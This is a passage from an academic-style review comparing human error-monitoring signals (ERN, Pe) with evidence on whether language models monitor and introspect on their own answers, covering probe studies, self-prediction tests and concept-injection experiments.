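A signal that reliably detects one thing can also be useless for detecting another. When Goel and colleagues switched on written reasoning in Qwen3-4B, their probe still detected inserted errors almost perfectly. But the model's accuracy fell from 27.9% to 1.2% on the problems with inserted errors, and from 29.1% to 12.8% on the unaltered ones. The unchanged probe reading therefore did not indicate that the model was failing far more often. Similarly, the correctness probe from Subhnil and colleagues was well calibrated overall but missed most failures of one type.

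### Whether there are two monitors

In people, the evidence for two monitors is that some errors produce a Pe without an ERN, and that some patients report errors normally despite a greatly reduced ERN. A signal on unreported errors is not enough to show that two monitors exist, because a single signal with a high reporting threshold would produce the same pattern.

Kumaran and colleagues argue for a different division in models, between producing an answer and evaluating it. Their idea of second-order confidence follows Fleming and Daw's theory of human decisions.

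The stored signal seems partly separate from token probability. However, the signal and the model's verdict on the answer seem to reflect largely the same evaluation, so the results do not suggest a hidden monitor that conflicts with the model's report. The probe's score after the answer had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly the model favoured "Y" over "N" when it judged the answer, 0.60 with stated confidence, and only 0.21 with token probability. Stated confidence, which the model had given under a separate prompt, may be a noisier expression of the same evaluation.

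Kumaran and colleagues also report that the direction predicting the verdict was almost orthogonal to one predicting how reliably the model could answer the question (cosine 0.007). As with the probes that Miao and Ungar compared, two random directions would be about as close to orthogonal, so this adds little evidence that the two signals are separate. A stronger test would be to find a change that improves one signal and worsens the other. Researchers could try this in models by steering each signal separately, which they cannot do with the ERN and the Pe.

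### Whether models monitor themselves at all

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models "lack metacognition entirely". In their view, people have brain systems that detect conflict and error, while a model that writes "I'm not sure" is only continuing a pattern of language. They also argue that a model must always produce an answer and cannot withhold judgement as a person can.

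The patching experiments contradict part of this view. Altering a model's internal state after it answers changes the confidence it reports, so these reports can depend on an internal signal. Models can also decline to answer when given the option. The broader argument, that models do not form beliefs or justify them as people do, does not depend on whether such a signal exists.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, accept that models give somewhat informative ratings but question whether those ratings reflect self-knowledge. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve various problems, then looked at problems where one model said yes and another said no. If models know their own abilities, the one that said yes should do better. It did so only slightly more often than chance, and the advantage disappeared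 after the researchers accounted for which model was better overall.

On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but the reasoning models tried to solve those problems when asked about their confidence. Moran and Whiting also trained a simple classifier on features of the text the models wrote while judging their confidence. On half of the benchmarks, the classifier did better than the typical model's own yes-or-no answer, so that answer left out useful information.

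These results mainly concern predictions made before an attempt. The ERN and the Pe occur after a response, as does the signal that Kumaran and colleagues studied. A person may be unable to predict a slip and still notice it a moment later, so poor predictions before an attempt do not rule out error monitoring in models.

Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard for introspection. First, a report must depend on internal information unavailable from the input. Second, the model must represent something about its own processing, such as "I guessed this answer". A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever hidden-state values become unusually large could be accurate without meeting the second condition.

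They applied this standard to experiments in which researchers add a concept to a model's hidden states and ask the model whether it detects an injected "thought". Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the hidden states alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection on ordinary trials, but it did on 11% of trials with a real injection and 49% of trials with only the altered prompt. When Llama-3.1-70B could also choose "prompt manipulation", it labelled 40% of real injections correctly and 38% as prompt manipulations under one wording. The models may therefore have detected something unusual without identifying it as a change to their hidden states.

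Kumaran and colleagues use "second-order" to mean that a partly separate process evaluates the answer, while Singh and colleagues use it to mean that the model represents its own processing. There is good evidence that Gemma's stored signal is second-order in the first sense, but not in the second. When Gemma judged an answer, the question and the answer were both in the prompt, so it could have checked the answer as it would check anyone else's. It was better at rejecting another model's wrong answers than its own.

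The ERN would not clearly meet the second condition either. It can begin before the movement produces any feedback, so it uses information from inside the brain. But a circuit could compare the commanded response with the required one without representing that comparison as a fact about itself. Singh and colleagues acknowledge having no direct test for this condition. A model's failure to meet it is therefore weak evidence that models differ from people.

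*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) takes a position between these and treats answering questions and monitoring the answers as separate abilities. It cites work from 2025 in which Ackerman used two games to test whether models act on internal confidence signals, and found limited metacognition that depended on the context. This finding fits the other evidence better than a complete absence of monitoring would, but it does not establish introspection.

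Researchers could test for privileged access by having two equally capable models judge the same answers, half written by each. If each model judged its own answers better than the other model did, it would probably be using information that was not in the text.
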